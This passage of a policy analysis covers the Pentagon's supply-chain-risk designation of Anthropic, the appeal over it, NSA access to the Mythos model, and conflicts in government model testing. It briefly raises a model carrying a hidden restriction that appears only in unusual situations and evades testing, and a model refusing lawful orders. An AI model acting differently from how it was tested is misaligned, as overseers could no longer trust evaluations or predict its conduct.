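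Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's argument is weakest for copies of Claude already on classified networks. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate those copies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. Testing each new version reduces this risk, but it can miss a restriction that appears only in unusual situations.

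The same reasoning could apply to nearly any AI company, since they all train and update their models. OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic in one respect, because it can update its safety checks while the Pentagon is using its models. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

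Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

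The request still appeared to be pending in early December. Until the court or the Pentagon changes this, military contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but civilian agencies can use it.

The Pentagon shows no sign of changing its position. Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court case, and he may have been thinking of the older restrictions.

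Anthropic had gone public the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so losing the Pentagon's business doesn't seem to threaten its survival. A small company that sells mainly to the military would find the threat of losing that business much harder to resist.

### The NSA's exception

The NSA had Mythos by April, a month after the designation, even though the ban should have kept the agency from using it. Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary on 17 April to discuss government use of the model. Axios reported that the next steps were expected to focus on departments other than the Pentagon, which makes the NSA's access more surprising because the agency is part of the Pentagon.

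Officials have not publicly explained the legal basis for the exception. The June memorandum allows temporary exceptions for testing, which would fit officials' description of the NSA's work with Mythos as "experimental". But the NSA had the model before the memorandum, so its access must have begun on some other basis. Michael gave a political explanation in May, calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with.

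Press reports describe the exception as applying to the NSA and don't mention Cyber Command. If the exception covers only the NSA, the task force's NSA experts might be able to test Mythos, while the Cyber Command officer in charge could not use it without separate permission. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, and Rudd might have found a way around that limit.

In mid-June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to Mythos 5 and the related public model, Fable 5. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

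Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency might still have access to earlier versions. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack government networks to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos because their access came through Project Glasswing.

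These teams had apparently been getting dramatic results. Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized test of internal networks. How much the teams achieved is therefore uncertain, but the order probably interrupted work that was helping to protect American systems.

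The administration issued the order about a week after the president's memorandum told agencies to make sure their AI would be available when they needed it. The memorandum protects agencies from interference by companies and adversaries, but this interruption came from another government department. The administration lifted the restrictions about two weeks after imposing them, without a public explanation.

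### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued in his meeting with Amodei that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. On this view, Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and voters can replace them. A company's executives are unelected, usually can't see the secret intelligence behind an operation, and might object in the middle of a war. Hegseth told senators in April that Amodei shouldn't have "sole decision-making over what we do".

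Anthropic proposed only two limits, before a sale, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. A general-purpose model also differs from a missile. The same model that translates a Russian message can search millions of Americans' records, and its maker may know that it isn't reliable enough to choose targets on its own. A promise to obey the law could still allow surveillance using purchased data.

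Some Google employees want stricter limits than Anthropic does. More than 560 of them signed an open letter urging their chief executive to keep the government from using the company's AI in any classified military operations, according to Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*. Google appeared on the Pentagon's list three days after that report. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

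Refusing all classified work, as the Google workers propose, would avoid a practical problem with Anthropic's position. Anthropic can't monitor an isolated copy of Claude, so it has to either trust the government to respect the contract or train the model to refuse prohibited uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear such training. But the workers' approach would also keep Google's AI out of uses that few people object to, such as finding flaws in the military's own networks.

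The government's best argument is that it should not have to buy a tool that might refuse a lawful order. That justifies choosing another supplier, and perhaps keeping Claude out of weapons that other companies build for the Pentagon, but not the original ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. That ban would have punished the company even where its limits on Claude could not affect a military operation.

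### The NSA as tester, customer and defender

The June order and memorandum give the NSA several jobs that can conflict. Rudd decides which models are covered, while his deputy says the agency wants access to all of them. The NSA also helps run a new Treasury-led clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The agency is supposed to help companies protect their models from theft while it continues to break into foreign networks.

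There are good reasons to combine some of this work. Few people know how to judge whether a model could break into a well-defended network, and many of them work for the NSA. They can test models against classified systems that outsiders can't see. A tester who has used such models in real work should also write better tests than someone who has only read about them.

The conflict is sharpest over early access. Suppose a developer gives the NSA a new model 30 days before anyone else, and the agency's testers use it to find ten zero-days in a popular web browser. As a defender, the NSA should want the browser's maker to get the model quickly, but as a spy agency it benefits from every week in which nobody else can find those flaws. The order says access should come with conditions on the government's use of the model, but the public doesn't know whether those conditions prevent the NSA from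 using it for spying.

In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, while the NSA kept its own access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* suggests that the government appeared to be trying to monopolize the model.

The refusal may have had other reasons, including a recent breach of Anthropic's controlled access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that officials also thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. There is no public evidence that the NSA asked for the refusal, and in June Anthropic announced a larger expansion.

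Civilian defenders also had less access than the NSA. CISA did not have Mythos in April, though Anthropic had briefed it on the model. Axios could not determine whether turmoil at the agency, which the administration had been shrinking, was partly to blame. To narrow this gap, the June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

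WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that the government will share its test results with developers only "as appropriate" and has set no deadlines for responding. Because the criteria are classified, a developer has little chance of contesting a decision. A developer may also be negotiating a sale to the agency that is judging its model, and either side could let the sale influence the test.

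Giving all the testing to a civilian agency would reduce these conflicts but might create others. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. In April the administration pushed out the center's new leader after four days because he had worked with Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Sabin.

A better arrangement would probably keep the NSA's testers but separate them from its hackers, and let someone other than Rudd help developers choose which companies get early access. Any flaws the testers found could go straight into the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Because the NSA receives the submissions, other agencies would need a way to check that none were missing.
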